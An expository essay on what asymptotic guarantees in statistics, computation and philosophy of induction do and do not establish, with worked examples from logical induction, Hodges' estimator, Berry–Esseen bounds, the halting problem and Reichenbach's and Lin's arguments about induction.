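# Asymptotic-only guarantees: a weakness of a theory, or proof that its aims can be met?

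## What an asymptotic guarantee is and why its worth is disputed

An asymptotic guarantee is a theorem about what holds in the limit as some resource, such as data, time or computing power, grows without bound. Such theorems are common in statistics, the theory of algorithms and the formal study of learning, and many of them do not establish what happens at any particular finite amount of the resource. In a 2017 forum thread, a critic objected that the results on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, hold only in the limit. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, replied that the same is true of "half of theoretical computer science". In her view, the result is an existence proof, which shows that an algorithm with certain desired properties exists, whether or not anybody could usefully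 run it.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe an algorithm that revises its probabilities day after day, and they prove a long list of properties for it. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that the nth digit is a 7, for large n. They concede that the properties hold "asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit", and they call their own account of the subject impractical. Both sides accept the proofs but disagree about how much a theorem of this form is worth.

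### The terms

A sequence of errors has the *limit* zero if, for every tolerance, however small, there is a point after which the errors stay below that tolerance. The errors 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have the limit zero, and for a tolerance of 0.01 the point comes after the hundredth term. The definition requires only that such a point exist. Replacing the first billion terms with 1 would leave the limit at zero, so a theorem that establishes only a limit is compatible with any behaviour over any finite number of terms.

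Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two claims about a slow computer program, that it will output 0 and that it will output 1. The two claims cannot both be true, but a reasoner whose beliefs are consistent in the limit may give each a probability of 100% until it finishes running the program, and correct itself only then. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore list approximate consistency at finite times as a separate desirable property.

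The *rate* is how fast the error shrinks as the resource grows. If the error after n observations is 1/√n, reaching an error of 0.001 takes a million observations. At 1/n it takes a thousand, and at 1/2ⁿ it takes ten. Statements of a rate usually leave out the *constant factor*, the fixed number that multiplies it. Errors of 1/n and 1,000,000/n shrink at the same rate, and the standard notation O(1/n) covers both, but reaching 0.001 takes a thousand observations in the first case and a billion in the second. A rate with an unknown constant is therefore still an asymptotic statement, though it is more informative than the limit alone.

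A *finite bound* holds at a stated finite amount of the resource. When the resource is data, it is usually called a finite-sample bound. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias n times and estimates the bias by the share of heads. The law of large numbers is an asymptotic guarantee that this estimate converges to the true value. Hoeffding's inequality gives a finite bound for the same estimate: the probability of an error of t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). With 1,000 flips and t = 0.05, the bound is about 1.3%. With 100 flips and the same t, it is 121%, which is true but useless because no probability exceeds 100%. A correct bound that is too weak to exclude anything is called *vacuous*. A finite bound can therefore be fully explicit and still be no help at the amount of the resource somebody has.

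The same formula also gives the number of flips needed for a chosen accuracy and confidence. Anyone who wants an error below 0.05 with 99% confidence can calculate before the first flip that 1,060 flips are enough. A rate is *computable* when an algorithm can work out the waiting time in advance, so the user knows when to stop.

A *mistake bound* caps the total number or size of a learner's errors but doesn't give a date by which they will end. For example, a learner might have 1,024 forecasters, one of whom is always right, and each day follow the majority of those who have not yet made a mistake. Each time the learner is wrong, at least half of the remaining forecasters are wrong too and drop out. After ten mistakes only the perfect forecaster can be left, so the learner never makes more than ten. Such a bound is often strong, but the tenth mistake could come on day ten or day ten billion,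 and before then the learner may be unable to tell whether it will make another.

*Regret* measures how much worse a learner does in total than the best strategy in some comparison class. If a learner makes 30 wrong forecasts over 100 days and the best of five rival forecasters makes 22, the learner's regret is 8, or 0.08 a day. Theorems about regret typically bound its growth. If total regret after T days is at most √T, the daily average is at most 0.1 after 100 days and 0.01 after 10,000. A learner with low regret can still forecast badly if every strategy in the comparison class does too. If it makes 46 errors in 100 days and its best rival makes 45, its regret is only 1, but it does hardly better than tossing a coin.

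### Two ways to find a square root

The critic in the 2017 thread illustrated the objection with root-finding. The task is to solve x² = 2, whose positive solution is √2, or about 1.41421356.

Newton's method for computing √2 starts from a guess x and replaces it with the average of x and 2/x. From 1 it gives 1.5, then 1.41667, then 1.414216. Another method lists all the positive fractions in some order, squares one at each step, and keeps the fraction whose square has come closest to 2 so far. This also converges, because there are fractions arbitrarily close to √2 and each one eventually appears in the list. Both methods satisfy the same limit theorem: as the number of steps grows without bound, the distance between the current answer and √2 tends to zero.

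How far apart the search and Newton's method are depends on the order of the list. One option is to sort fractions by the sum of numerator and denominator (1/1, then 1/2 and 2/1, then 1/3, 2/2 and 3/1, and so on). Newton's answers are also fractions, so one can look up when the search first reaches an answer at least as accurate.

| Newton's step | Answer | Distance from √2 | Place of the same fraction in the list |
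|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/1 | 0.41 | 1st |
| 1 | 3/2 | 0.086 | 9th |
| 2 | 17/12 | 0.0025 | 395th |
| 3 | 577/408 | 0.0000021 | 484,213th |
| 4 | 665857/470832 | 0.0000000000016 | about 646 billionth |

That order is favourable, but the limit theorem holds for every order. There are infinitely many fractions above 1,000, so a list may begin with 10¹⁰⁰ of them, and the best answer after 10¹⁰⁰ tests would still be wrong by more than 998. Such a list exists for any number in place of 10¹⁰⁰, so no waiting time is valid for all orders. The critic suspected that the logical induction algorithm, which takes up an infinite list of trading strategies one after another in an arbitrary order, might be more like this search than like Newton's method.

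Newton's method also has a finite bound. One line of algebra shows that the new error equals the square of the old error divided by twice the old guess. Every guess here is at least 1, so the error after each step is at most half the square of the previous error. Knowing only that √2 lies between 1 and 1.5, one can calculate in advance that six steps will leave an error below 10⁻³⁸.

The contrast needs two qualifications. First, Newton's method is in general fast only close to the solution. For the equation x²⁰ = 1 and a starting guess of 0.5, the first step jumps to about 26,215, and the method then needs roughly two hundred steps to come within 4% of the solution at 1. Four more steps bring the error below one part in a billion. The theorem about the method's rate is correct throughout, but it does not help predict the error during the first two hundred steps. Second, the search has the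 advantage that squaring a candidate shows how good it is. Somebody who runs through the fractions in an unknown order cannot tell how long the wait will be, but will recognise a good enough answer when it comes. Many objects with asymptotic guarantees allow no such check. When a logical inductor gives an unproved conjecture a probability of 60%, nobody can tell from that figure how far it is from the value it will finally settle on.

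### Three complaints that people run together

People who object that a guarantee is "only asymptotic" may mean that it gives no rate of convergence, that the rate is too slow to be useful, or that it relies on an object no algorithm can compute. Each problem needs a different fix, and a theory can have one without the others.

The objection to the search through the fractions in arbitrary order is that its guarantee gives no rate of convergence. Often a rate is missing only because the first paper on a subject proves convergence and later papers work out how fast it happens. Sometimes, though, the gap provably cannot be closed, as Garrabrant and colleagues show for logical induction. For every provable sentence and every tolerance, there is a day after which the probability stays within that tolerance of 1, but no algorithm can calculate such a day in advance for all provable sentences.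 Such an algorithm could be used to decide which sentences are provable, which logicians have long known to be impossible for any theory that can describe computations. The result covers every logical inductor, but it does not exclude useful rates for restricted families of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem.

If a method's convergence rate is known, we can calculate whether it is too slow to use. For example, if the error after n steps is 1/ln n, reducing it to 0.01 takes e¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 3 × 10⁴³, and a machine doing a billion steps a second would need vastly longer than the age of the universe. Methods with explicit finite bounds can also be too slow. Trying every setting of 300 on-off switches is certain to find the best one, but it can take up to 2³⁰⁰ trials, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The remedy in both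 cases is a better algorithm or a narrower problem, and the theorem at least gives a figure to improve on.

The complaint that nobody can compute the object applies, for instance, to the universal semimeasure, an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations, and more weight to simpler ones. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, it predicts as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount of error. This guarantee is excellent at finite times. If a program 100 bits long generates the true probabilities, the semimeasure's total extra loss stays below about 100 bits however long the sequence runs. But no algorithm can output its predictions. An algorithm can approach them from below, but it can never determine how close it is. Garrabrant and colleagues also cite a 2013 scheme by Marcus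 Hutter and others for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, which cannot even be approximated computably.

Solomonoff's predictor thus has a strong finite bound but no algorithm, while logical induction has an algorithm but lacks such a bound. Garrabrant and colleagues put computability first on their list of desiderata. They also prove that logical induction's beliefs dominate the universal semimeasure, meaning they give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the semimeasure gives it, but this holds only for the beliefs in the limit. Their theory avoids the objection about computability but is open to the one about rates. That may well be a good exchange, but anyone who complains that the theory is "only asymptotic" should make clear which of the two objections they mean.

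### What to ask of such a theorem

Someone judging an asymptotic guarantee can start with the wording of the theorem and then consider what relying on it would require. This order saves work, because there is little point in estimating constants if the limit is in a resource that the user will never have more of.

1. What grows without bound, and does one waiting time serve all cases or does each case have its own?
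2. Does convergence in the long run give any reason to trust the belief or estimate that somebody holds today?
3. If the theorem is an existence proof, what does it prove possible, and was that in doubt beforehand?
4. With the constants and exponents filled in, how long does the algorithm take on an input of realistic size?
5. How much data must a learner see before the guarantee excludes anything?
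6. What can an agent lose while it is still learning, and can it win those losses back?

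## How to read the statement: what grows, and for which cases the limit holds

The statistician Lucien Le Cam, who proved many limit theorems himself, wrote in 1986 that such theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n", where n is usually the number of observations. *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT* (Geyer, 2012) gives the example of an estimator that ignores the data and reports 42 until it has 10¹⁰ observations, then follows the standard method. In the limit it is exactly as good as the standard method, because what an estimator does at finitely many sample sizes doesn't affect the limit. Le Cam thought that limit theorems could suggest methods, which then had to be checked on the case at hand. He would have preferred explicit approximation bounds, but found those he could prove were often too crude to use.

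Nobody proposes to report 42, but statisticians have recommended estimators with a milder form of the same defect. Readers can find the defect by checking which cases a theorem covers and the order of its quantifiers.

### One waiting time or many

Most limit theorems cover a family of cases, such as all the biases a coin could have. Let e(n, θ) be the error after n observations in case θ.

- *Pointwise convergence*: for every case θ and every tolerance ε > 0, there is an N such that e(n, θ) < ε for all n ≥ N.
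- *Uniform convergence*: for every tolerance ε > 0, there is an N such that e(n, θ) < ε for all n ≥ N and every case θ.

N may depend on θ in the pointwise definition because it comes after θ. In the uniform definition N comes first, so the same waiting time has to work for every θ.

Suppose somebody flips a coin to find out whether it can land heads. If the probability of heads is p, the chance of seeing no heads in n flips is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero for every p above zero. Getting this chance below 1% takes 44 flips if p is 0.1, 4,603 flips if p is 0.001, and about 4.6 million if p is one in a million. The convergence is only pointwise, because for any number of flips there is a coin that can land heads but probably won't in that many flips. Estimating the coin's bias takes a number of flips that doesn't depend on p, because Hoeffding's inequality does not contain p. For every coin,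 1,060 flips are enough to give an error below 0.05 with 99% confidence.

Outside knowledge can turn a pointwise guarantee into a uniform one. For example, someone who knows that p is either zero or at least 0.001 can stop after 4,603 flips. Learning theory requires this kind of uniformity over all the rules a learner might choose, whereas in the convergence theorem for logical induction, the waiting time depends on the provable sentence.

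### Hodges' estimator

In 1922 Ronald Fisher conjectured that, in well-behaved problems, no estimator could have a smaller limiting variance than maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. Delatte (2022) recounts in *Superefficient estimation and Le Cam's rescue* that most statisticians believed the conjecture by the late 1940s, and that Joseph Hodges produced a counterexample in 1951.

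The observations in his example follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. Maximum likelihood estimates the mean by the sample mean. Hodges' estimator does the same, except that it equals 0 whenever the sample mean is at most n^(−1/4) in absolute value. If the true mean is not zero, this threshold becomes much smaller than the true mean's absolute value as n grows, and the two estimators almost always agree. If the true mean is zero, the sample mean typically differs from it by about n^(−1/2), which is far less than the threshold when n is large, so Hodges' estimator is nearly always exactly right. Hodges' estimator is therefore asymptotically at least as good as the sample mean at every fixed true mean, and much better at zero.

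Now let n be 10,000 and the true mean 0.05. The threshold is 0.1 and the standard error of the sample mean is 0.01, so the sample mean would have to be five standard errors too high to exceed the threshold. That happens less than once in three million samples, so the estimate is almost always 0, with a squared error of 0.0025. The average squared error of the sample mean is 1/n, or 0.0001, which is 25 times smaller.

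More data do not fix this, because the range of true means where the estimator does badly shifts as the sample grows. Wu and Zhou (2016), in *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection*, prove that when the true mean is half the threshold, the error of Hodges' estimator is at least half the threshold in every sample. Its average squared error is then at least √n/4 times the plain mean's, a ratio that grows without bound. The table gives the average squared error of Hodges' estimator as a multiple of the plain mean's.

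| Observations | Threshold | True mean fixed at 0.05 | True mean at half the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.29 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 25 | 25 |
| 160,000 | 0.05 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 1 | 250 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 2,500 |

The limit theorem applies to columns like the third, where the true mean is fixed. The ratio there settles at 1, though it passes through 200 on the way. For a true mean of θ, the recovery takes roughly 1/θ⁴ observations: 160,000 for 0.05, a hundred million for 0.01 and a trillion for 0.001. In the last column, the true mean moves toward zero along with the region where the estimator does badly. That column does not show the worst case, since at n = 10,000 the ratio peaks at about 69, for a true mean near 0.088. As Delatte notes, the values at which the estimator does badly change with n, so the problem does not appear in the limit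 at any fixed value.

It also matters which quantity converges. Hodges' estimator is never further from the truth than the sample mean's error plus the threshold, so its error goes to zero uniformly. But its error relative to the sample mean's does not converge uniformly. That is acceptable for somebody who needs only a rough figure, but not for somebody who chose the estimator for its supposed efficiency.

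Le Cam preserved most of Fisher's conjecture in 1953 by proving that an estimator can beat the bound only on a negligible set of true values. For Hodges' estimator, that set is the single point zero. Wu and Zhou reply that this is no reason to avoid the estimator, because an improvement at even one point would be worth having if the estimator did no worse elsewhere. But it does worse near zero, so its largest error over a small interval around zero is greater than that of maximum likelihood. Le Cam and Jaroslav Hájek later worked out this way of comparing estimators, and by this criterion no estimator beats maximum likelihood in the limit.

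### Inference after model selection

Researchers with many candidate explanatory variables often let the data decide which to keep, set the other coefficients to zero, and calculate confidence intervals as though they had known the right variables from the start. Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call it a myth that a consistent selection procedure justifies this. Such a procedure finds the right variables with probability approaching 1 as the sample size n grows, but this limit holds only pointwise, meaning for each fixed set of coefficients. At any given n, the procedure can drop coefficients that are still large enough to affect the intervals.

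Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, show that the problem affects every estimator that identifies zero coefficients with probability approaching 1. If all the true coefficients are zero, such an estimator almost always sets them all to zero when n is large. If one coefficient is instead s/√n, n observations cannot reliably distinguish this case from the first, so the estimator still sets them all to zero with probability approaching 1. Its squared error, multiplied by n, is then about s². Since s can be any number, the worst-case value of this scaled error grows without limit as n grows, while for ordinary least squares it stays bounded.

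Leeb and Pötscher tested SCAD, an estimator that Jianqing Fan and Runze Li had introduced in 2001. Fan and Li recommended it for its "oracle property", meaning that in the limit it does as well as if the zero coefficients were known in advance. Their simulation used a single set of true coefficients, with samples of 40 and 60 observations. Leeb and Pötscher repeated it with many sets of coefficients close to the original one and found that SCAD could do worse than least squares. When they tuned SCAD to have the oracle property, its worst-case performance relative to maximum likelihood declined as the sample grew.

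The problem is worse for confidence intervals than for estimates. *Confidence Sets Based on Sparse Estimators Are Necessarily Large* (2007) reviews results on the naive interval around Hodges' estimator, which is based on the estimator's limiting distribution. At each fixed true mean, the interval's coverage tends to the nominal level, but its lowest coverage over all true means tends to zero. With 10,000 observations, the naive 95% interval extends 0.0196 to either side of the estimate. If the true mean is 0.05, the interval never contains it. The estimate is either 0, in which case the interval ends at 0.0196, or more than 0.1 from zero, in which case the whole interval is more than 0.08 from zero.

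*Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* answers its title question largely in the negative, because a large sample does not guarantee a small error in that estimate either. Estimating the distribution directly is therefore not a reliable way to repair the intervals. *Uniform Asymptotic Inference and the Bootstrap After Model Selection* (2015) describes another approach, which conditions on the selection step instead. The resulting statistic has a known limiting distribution, under some restrictions on how the selection works.

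### From a limit to a finite bound

The central limit theorem concerns the sum of n independent observations from the same distribution. As n grows, the distribution of the rescaled sum approaches the normal curve. The Berry–Esseen theorem, from the early 1940s, bounds the error of that approximation at every n. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) gives the bound for observations with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability that the rescaled sum falls below any cut-off differs from the normal probability by at most Cβ/√n, where β is the average cubed absolute value of a single observation and C is a fixed constant.

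The value C = 0.4690 works for all distributions and all n. For variables with only two values, such as coin flips, Schulz proved that 0.4097 is enough. A fair coin, with heads as +1 and tails as −1, has β = 1, so the error is at most 0.041 for 100 flips and 0.0041 for 10,000.

These bounds are nearly exact. The probability of getting exactly 50 heads in 100 flips is 7.96%, so the true distribution jumps by that amount at 50, while the normal curve rises smoothly. A smooth curve must miss a jump by at least half the jump's height on one side. The proof of optimality in *Optimal normal approximation for symmetric statistics* (2026) also uses this fact. The error is therefore at least 0.0398 for 100 flips and 0.00399 for 10,000, about 3% below the upper bounds. For an unknown distribution with β = 1, one can calculate in advance that 2,200 observations are enough to keep the error below 0.01.

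The factor β determines how far the uniformity extends. After rescaling, a coin that lands heads on average once in a thousand flips has a β of about 31.6. The bound is about 1.29 for 100 flips, which is vacuous, and 0.13 for 10,000. As heads become rarer, β grows without limit, so no single n can give a good approximation for all coins, but one can for all coins with β below a stated ceiling.

Sharper asymptotic statements can be less useful at realistic sizes. He and Cheng prove that the constant 0.4097, which nobody can improve on for large n, is valid for every distribution once n reaches about 2 × exp(10¹⁷), a number with more than 4 × 10¹⁶ digits. They did not try to make this threshold small, and their proof settles a question about the best constant rather than helping anyone with data. They also cite an earlier bound, 0.4097β/√n + 3β²/n, whose second term becomes negligible as n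 grows. With β = 1 and 100 observations, this bound is 0.071, while the simple bound with 0.4690 is 0.047. The earlier bound is smaller only after about 2,560 observations.

### When no algorithm can tell how long to wait

A limit may exist without any computable rate, and the halting problem is the simplest example. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet a simple procedure gets every program right in the limit. It runs the program, guesses "does not halt" at every step, and changes the guess to "halts" if the program stops. The guess is always right for a program that never stops, and for one that stops at step five million it is wrong only until then. The guess changes at most once per program, which is about as strong as a mistake bound can be.

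Still, no algorithm can compute, for every program, a step after which the guess is final. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because we could compute the step, run the program until then, and take the guess at that point as the answer. The proof that logical inductors have no computable rate for all provable sentences uses the same idea.

A theorem can establish uniform convergence, meaning that one waiting time is enough for a whole class of cases, even when nobody has a general way of finding that time. For example, there are finitely many programs of at most 1,000 characters, so the longest running time among those that halt is long enough for all of them. But no algorithm can calculate a sufficient waiting time from the maximum program length, and as that length increases, the time needed eventually exceeds every function that an algorithm can compute.

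A single sequence of numbers can have the same defect, as Ernst Specker showed in 1949. Suppose we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. At stage n, we run the first n programs for n steps each and add up 1/2ᵏ for every program k that has halted. The total never decreases and never exceeds 1, so it has a limit, and each stage is easy to compute. Now suppose we could tell when the total was within less than 1/2ᵏ of its limit. If program k had not halted by then, it never would, because halting would add 1/2ᵏ and push the total past its limit. We could therefore again solve the halting problem. The computed totals may have many correct digits, but there is no general method for telling which digits are final.

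### Asymptotics without n

Geyer accepts Le Cam's remark but still defends the practice of asymptotics. He thinks statisticians should stop telling a story about growing samples, because an analyst has one data set and often there is no sensible way to imagine it growing. His example is data on Minnesota's school districts, which could grow only if the state annexed the neighbouring states and provinces.

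His alternative uses the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the data as a function of the unknown parameters. If its graph is close to a parabola, with nearly constant curvature, then the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately normal. This condition concerns the model and data at hand, and the argument does not need independent observations, the central limit theorem or a sample size that goes to infinity.

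Geyer's theorems establish that the estimate is as close to normal as anybody likes if the log likelihood is close enough to a parabola, but they do not give a number for how close is enough. He concedes that explicit bounds might again be too crude, so he relies on simulation. In the *parametric bootstrap*, one fits the model, generates many artificial data sets from it, applies the estimator to each, and looks at how far the estimates fall from the fitted parameters. He did this for a genetic model of an inherited trait, in which relatives' measurements are correlated. A confidence interval for heritability needed a correction for bias with 500 individuals, but with 2,000 the bias had gone and the bootstrap could not improve on the asymptotic formula.

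Geyer admits a circularity, since the general justification for the bootstrap is itself asymptotic. At any one parameter value, simulation is as accurate as computing time allows, but nobody knows the true value. For example, suppose that 10,000 observations have a sample mean of 0.05, so that Hodges' estimator reports 0. Simulating from a true mean of 0 would make the estimator look perfect, while simulating from 0.05 would show a squared error 25 times too large. Wu and Zhou distrust simulation for this reason, and point out that simulations of SCAD have supported both sides of the argument. Geyer's answer is to simulate over a region of parameter values. That works if the region is small enough to cover densely, and a worst-case theorem helps by showing which values to check.

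### Choosing what grows

Clifton (2019), in *The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument*, proposes treating an asymptotic framework as a scientific model of the finite case. The framework keeps the features that matter and drops complications that one hopes are small, and like any model it can be wrong. The choice of limit can then be judged by how well the framework fits the finite case.

Hodges' estimator is again a good test case. If the true mean stays at 0.05 while n grows, the limit predicts that the estimator's squared error will equal that of the plain mean. Clifton points to another framework, in which the true parameter changes as n grows. If the true mean is h/√n for a fixed h, it shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. Hodges' estimator then eventually returns 0, and its squared error tends to h² times that of the plain mean. With 10,000 observations, a true mean of 0.05 corresponds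 to h = 5, so this limit correctly predicts a ratio of 25. Both theorems are true, but only the second models that data set well.

*Nine and sixty ways*, a post on a statistics blog, makes a similar choice for clinical trials. Suppose a trial with 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of detecting the effect of a treatment that reduces a risk to 70% of its former level. If the number of patients grows while the effect stays the same, the chance of detection goes to 100%. Alternatively, the effect can shrink as the number of patients grows, so that the chance stays at 90%. The post favors the second limit because real trials are barely large enough to detect their effects, and the first limit leaves that fact out.

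The same choice applies to the number of unknown parameters. Twenty candidate variables give about a million possible models, and choosing among them becomes trivial if the number of variables stays fixed while the data accumulate. A geneticist with more candidate variables than patients learns little from that limit and needs one in which the number of variables also grows.

Letting the number of parameters grow can even change the value to which an estimator converges. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of ten objects twice on the same scale to estimate the variance of the scale's normally distributed errors. The unknowns are the ten weights and that variance. Maximum likelihood takes the average of each object's two readings as its weight, and estimates the variance by the mean squared distance of the readings from those averages. If the laboratory weighs the same ten objects more and more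 often, the estimate converges to the true variance. If it weighs more and more objects twice each, the estimate converges to half the true variance, because every new object adds an unknown weight along with its two readings. The original twenty readings could be the start of either sequence. The expected value of the estimate from those readings is exactly half the true variance, so the limit to trust here is the one with a growing number of objects.

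## Whether convergence in the long run supports a belief held now

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, used an asymptotic guarantee to defend induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can show induction to be reliable without assuming that the future will resemble the past, which is itself in doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument in 1938 but argued that we still have a reason to use induction. A doctor may not know whether an operation will save a patient, but if nothing else could, she has a reason to operate. Reichenbach thought the same was true of induction. It may fail, but if a series of events has a stable frequency, induction will find it in the long run.

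### Reichenbach's argument

Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly and calculates the share of heads after each toss. The *straight rule* estimates the limit of this share, if it has one, as the share observed so far. Its convergence is almost trivial because the estimates are the observed shares, so they converge exactly when the shares do.

Some sequences have no limit. If runs of heads and tails alternate, and each run is twice as long as the one before (one head, two tails, four heads and so on), the share of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, sets out Reichenbach's argument that the straight rule finds the limit if there is one, and that every method fails if there is none. The straight rule is therefore never worse than its rivals and may be better.

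Briesen thinks the weakest point is the claim that every method fails if there is no limit, because a soothsayer could still predict single events. Even without a soothsayer's powers, anyone who has spotted the pattern of doubling runs can predict each toss correctly. Reichenbach replied that a forecaster's success rate is a frequency, which the straight rule can find. Gerhard Schurz later turned this idea into *meta-induction*, which averages the forecasts of the available methods and gives more weight to those with better records. In the long run it does as well as the best of them.

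Meta-induction also has bounds on its regret after a finite number of predictions, and these are a much better reason to use it now than its performance in the limit. For example, with one standard choice of weights, ten rival methods and 1,000 predictions, its average error exceeds that of the best rival by at most 0.034, with error measured as the distance between a forecast of 0 to 1 and the outcome.

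Reichenbach also left out the option of making no prediction. If there is no limit to find, someone who suspends judgment at least avoids false beliefs. Briesen answers that people often have to predict in order to survive, which makes the defence partly practical.

### Other rules with the same limit

Wesley Salmon objected that infinitely many rules share the straight rule's guarantee. Any rule that adds a correction to the observed share will converge to the same limit if the correction shrinks to zero as the number of tosses grows.

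Suppose a coin has landed heads 70 times in 100 tosses. For m heads in n tosses, the rule (m − 60)/n gives an estimate of 10%. (It gives 0% if there are fewer than 60 heads.) The correction of 60/n tends to zero, so whenever the straight rule converges, this rule converges to the same limit. Another rule, m/(n + 600), treats the coin as if it had already landed tails 600 times, and also gives 10%. A third rule gives 10% until the billionth toss and then switches to the straight rule. The table shows the three rules' estimates if the share of heads stays at 70%.

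| Tosses | Straight rule | (m − 60)/n | m/(n + 600) | 10% until the billionth toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 64% | 43.8% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 69.4% | 66.0% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 69.99% | 69.96% | 10% |

A rule can give any estimate after any finite number of tosses and still converge in the long run, so convergence does not restrict what someone should expect from toss 101.

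Reichenbach answered that the straight rule is the simplest to handle and carries the smallest risk. Briesen adds that the other rules work only because they approach it. But a simple rule need not be accurate after 100 tosses, and the straight rule is not always the most sensible choice. If an ordinary coin lands heads seven times in ten, few people would estimate its long-run share of heads at 70%, as the straight rule does. The rule (m + 300)/(n + 600) gives 50.3%, which is more plausible, and it has the same limit as the straight rule.

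Salmon tried to single out the straight rule in *On Vindicating Induction* (1963) by adding further conditions. The estimates for all possible outcomes must add up to 100%, which excludes the rule (m − 60)/n, because it gives 10% for heads and 0% for tails. The estimates also must not depend on the language used to describe the data. Suppose a die shows a six 20 times in 60 throws, and a rule adds one imaginary throw for every category. With the categories "six" and "not six", the estimate for a six is 21/62, or 33.9%. With a category for each face, it is 21/66, or 31.8%. The straight rule gives 33.3% in both cases.

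However, the straight rule can also give conflicting predictions, depending on the predicates used. Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue, so the straight rule projects both properties onto emeralds first observed later, which cannot have both. Salmon therefore had to restrict the predicates to which the rule applies. That restriction and the requirement that a rule not depend on language both apply at every sample size, and neither follows from convergence.

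In *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, Huber accepts that the rules are equally good for finding the limit. He compares them to drinks that all quench thirst, and concludes that someone who wants to find the limit should use a rule of this kind. He makes no such claim about predicting the next event. Narrowing the conclusion in this way saves Reichenbach's argument, but leaves someone who has to bet on the next toss without advice.

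### Asking for the strongest convergence a problem allows

Formal learning theory offers a way to choose among convergent methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* traces it to work by Hilary Putnam in 1963 and Mark Gold in 1967, and Kevin Kelly and Clark Glymour developed it as a theory of scientific method. Learning theorists specify the possible answers to a question and the data sequences that might appear, then determine the strongest form of convergence any method could achieve. A good method should achieve it.

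For example, a biologist observes ravens one at a time and wants to know whether all ravens are black. She assumes that if there is a non-black raven, she will eventually see one. Uniform convergence is impossible because no method can guarantee the right answer by a fixed date, since the first non-black raven may turn up after that date. But she can achieve pointwise convergence by answering "yes" until she sees a non-black raven and "no" from then on.

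She could also converge by answering "no" for the first 100 ravens and then switching to that method, but she might then have to change her mind more often. If the first white raven is the 200th, she goes from "no" to "yes" and back to "no", while the usual inductive method never requires more than one change. Suspending judgment for the first 100 ravens would instead give her the right answer later if all ravens are black, and in no case sooner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oliver Schulte showed in 1999 that the usual inductive method is the only one that reaches the truth as efficiently as possible with the fewest retractions.

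This does restrict what the biologist may say after a single raven, because every retraction counts, whenever it happens. The restriction depends on which goals one adds to convergence, and some have odd consequences. Huber, for instance, singles out a rule that reaches true generalisations as fast as possible and, subject to that, drops false ones as fast as possible. Before anyone has seen a raven, that rule accepts both that all ravens are black and that none is.

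### Lin's argument about the hidden raven

The guarantee of convergence depends on the biologist's assumption that she would eventually see any white raven. Without it, a white raven might stay hidden for ever, and her observations would be the same as if all ravens were black, so no method could be right in both situations. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, calls this the hard raven problem and argues that learning theorists gave up on it too soon, since they could still have looked for the best convergence that it allows.

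Lin considers three properties that a method might have:

- It converges *almost everywhere* if, for each answer, the situations where that answer is true and the method fails form a negligible set. A set is negligible if, after any finite run of data, some further data would rule it out for good.
- It converges on a *maximal domain* if no other method converges in all the same situations and in others as well.
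- It is *stable* if, once it gives the true answer, it never gives that answer up.

Among the situations where some raven is not black, those where no nonblack raven ever appears are negligible, because one could always still appear. A method can therefore fail in all of these negligible situations and still converge almost everywhere. Lin proves that some method has all three properties, and that every such method favours induction. It never answers "no" before a nonblack raven has appeared, and if none ever appears, it eventually answers "yes" and keeps that answer.

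To see why counterinduction fails, suppose a method answers "no" to the question "Are all ravens black?" after observing 100 black ravens. Stability requires it to keep answering "no" whenever "no" is true. No further data can rule out an unobserved white raven, so the method must answer "no" whatever it observes next. It is then wrong forever in every situation that begins with those 100 observations and has only black ravens. These situations are not negligible, so the method does not converge almost everywhere.

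Requiring convergence on the maximal domain is necessary to rule out scepticism. A sceptical method could suspend judgment as long as every observation is of a black raven, and behave inductively once it has seen anything else. It would be stable, and it would converge almost everywhere, because it fails on only one sequence of data, which is negligible. But the plain inductive method converges in all the same situations and also when every observation is of a black raven.

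Lin's conclusion about how people ought to reason needs two further premises, which he calls evaluative. One ranks his modes of convergence from lower to higher ideals, and the other requires the best methods to achieve the highest ideal that a problem allows. A sceptic can accept the theorem and reject the ranking. Somebody who never answers is never wrong, yet meets none of the modes that Lin ranks, because they all require convergence at least almost everywhere. Lin also warns against simply ignoring negligible situations, since each individual situation, including the actual one, is negligible by his definition.

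His theorem forbids guessing "no" at any stage before a nonblack raven appears, but it requires guessing "yes" only eventually. A biologist who suspends judgment for the first billion ravens and then reasons inductively has all three properties. The argument therefore rules out counterinduction now, but it rules out scepticism only as a permanent policy.

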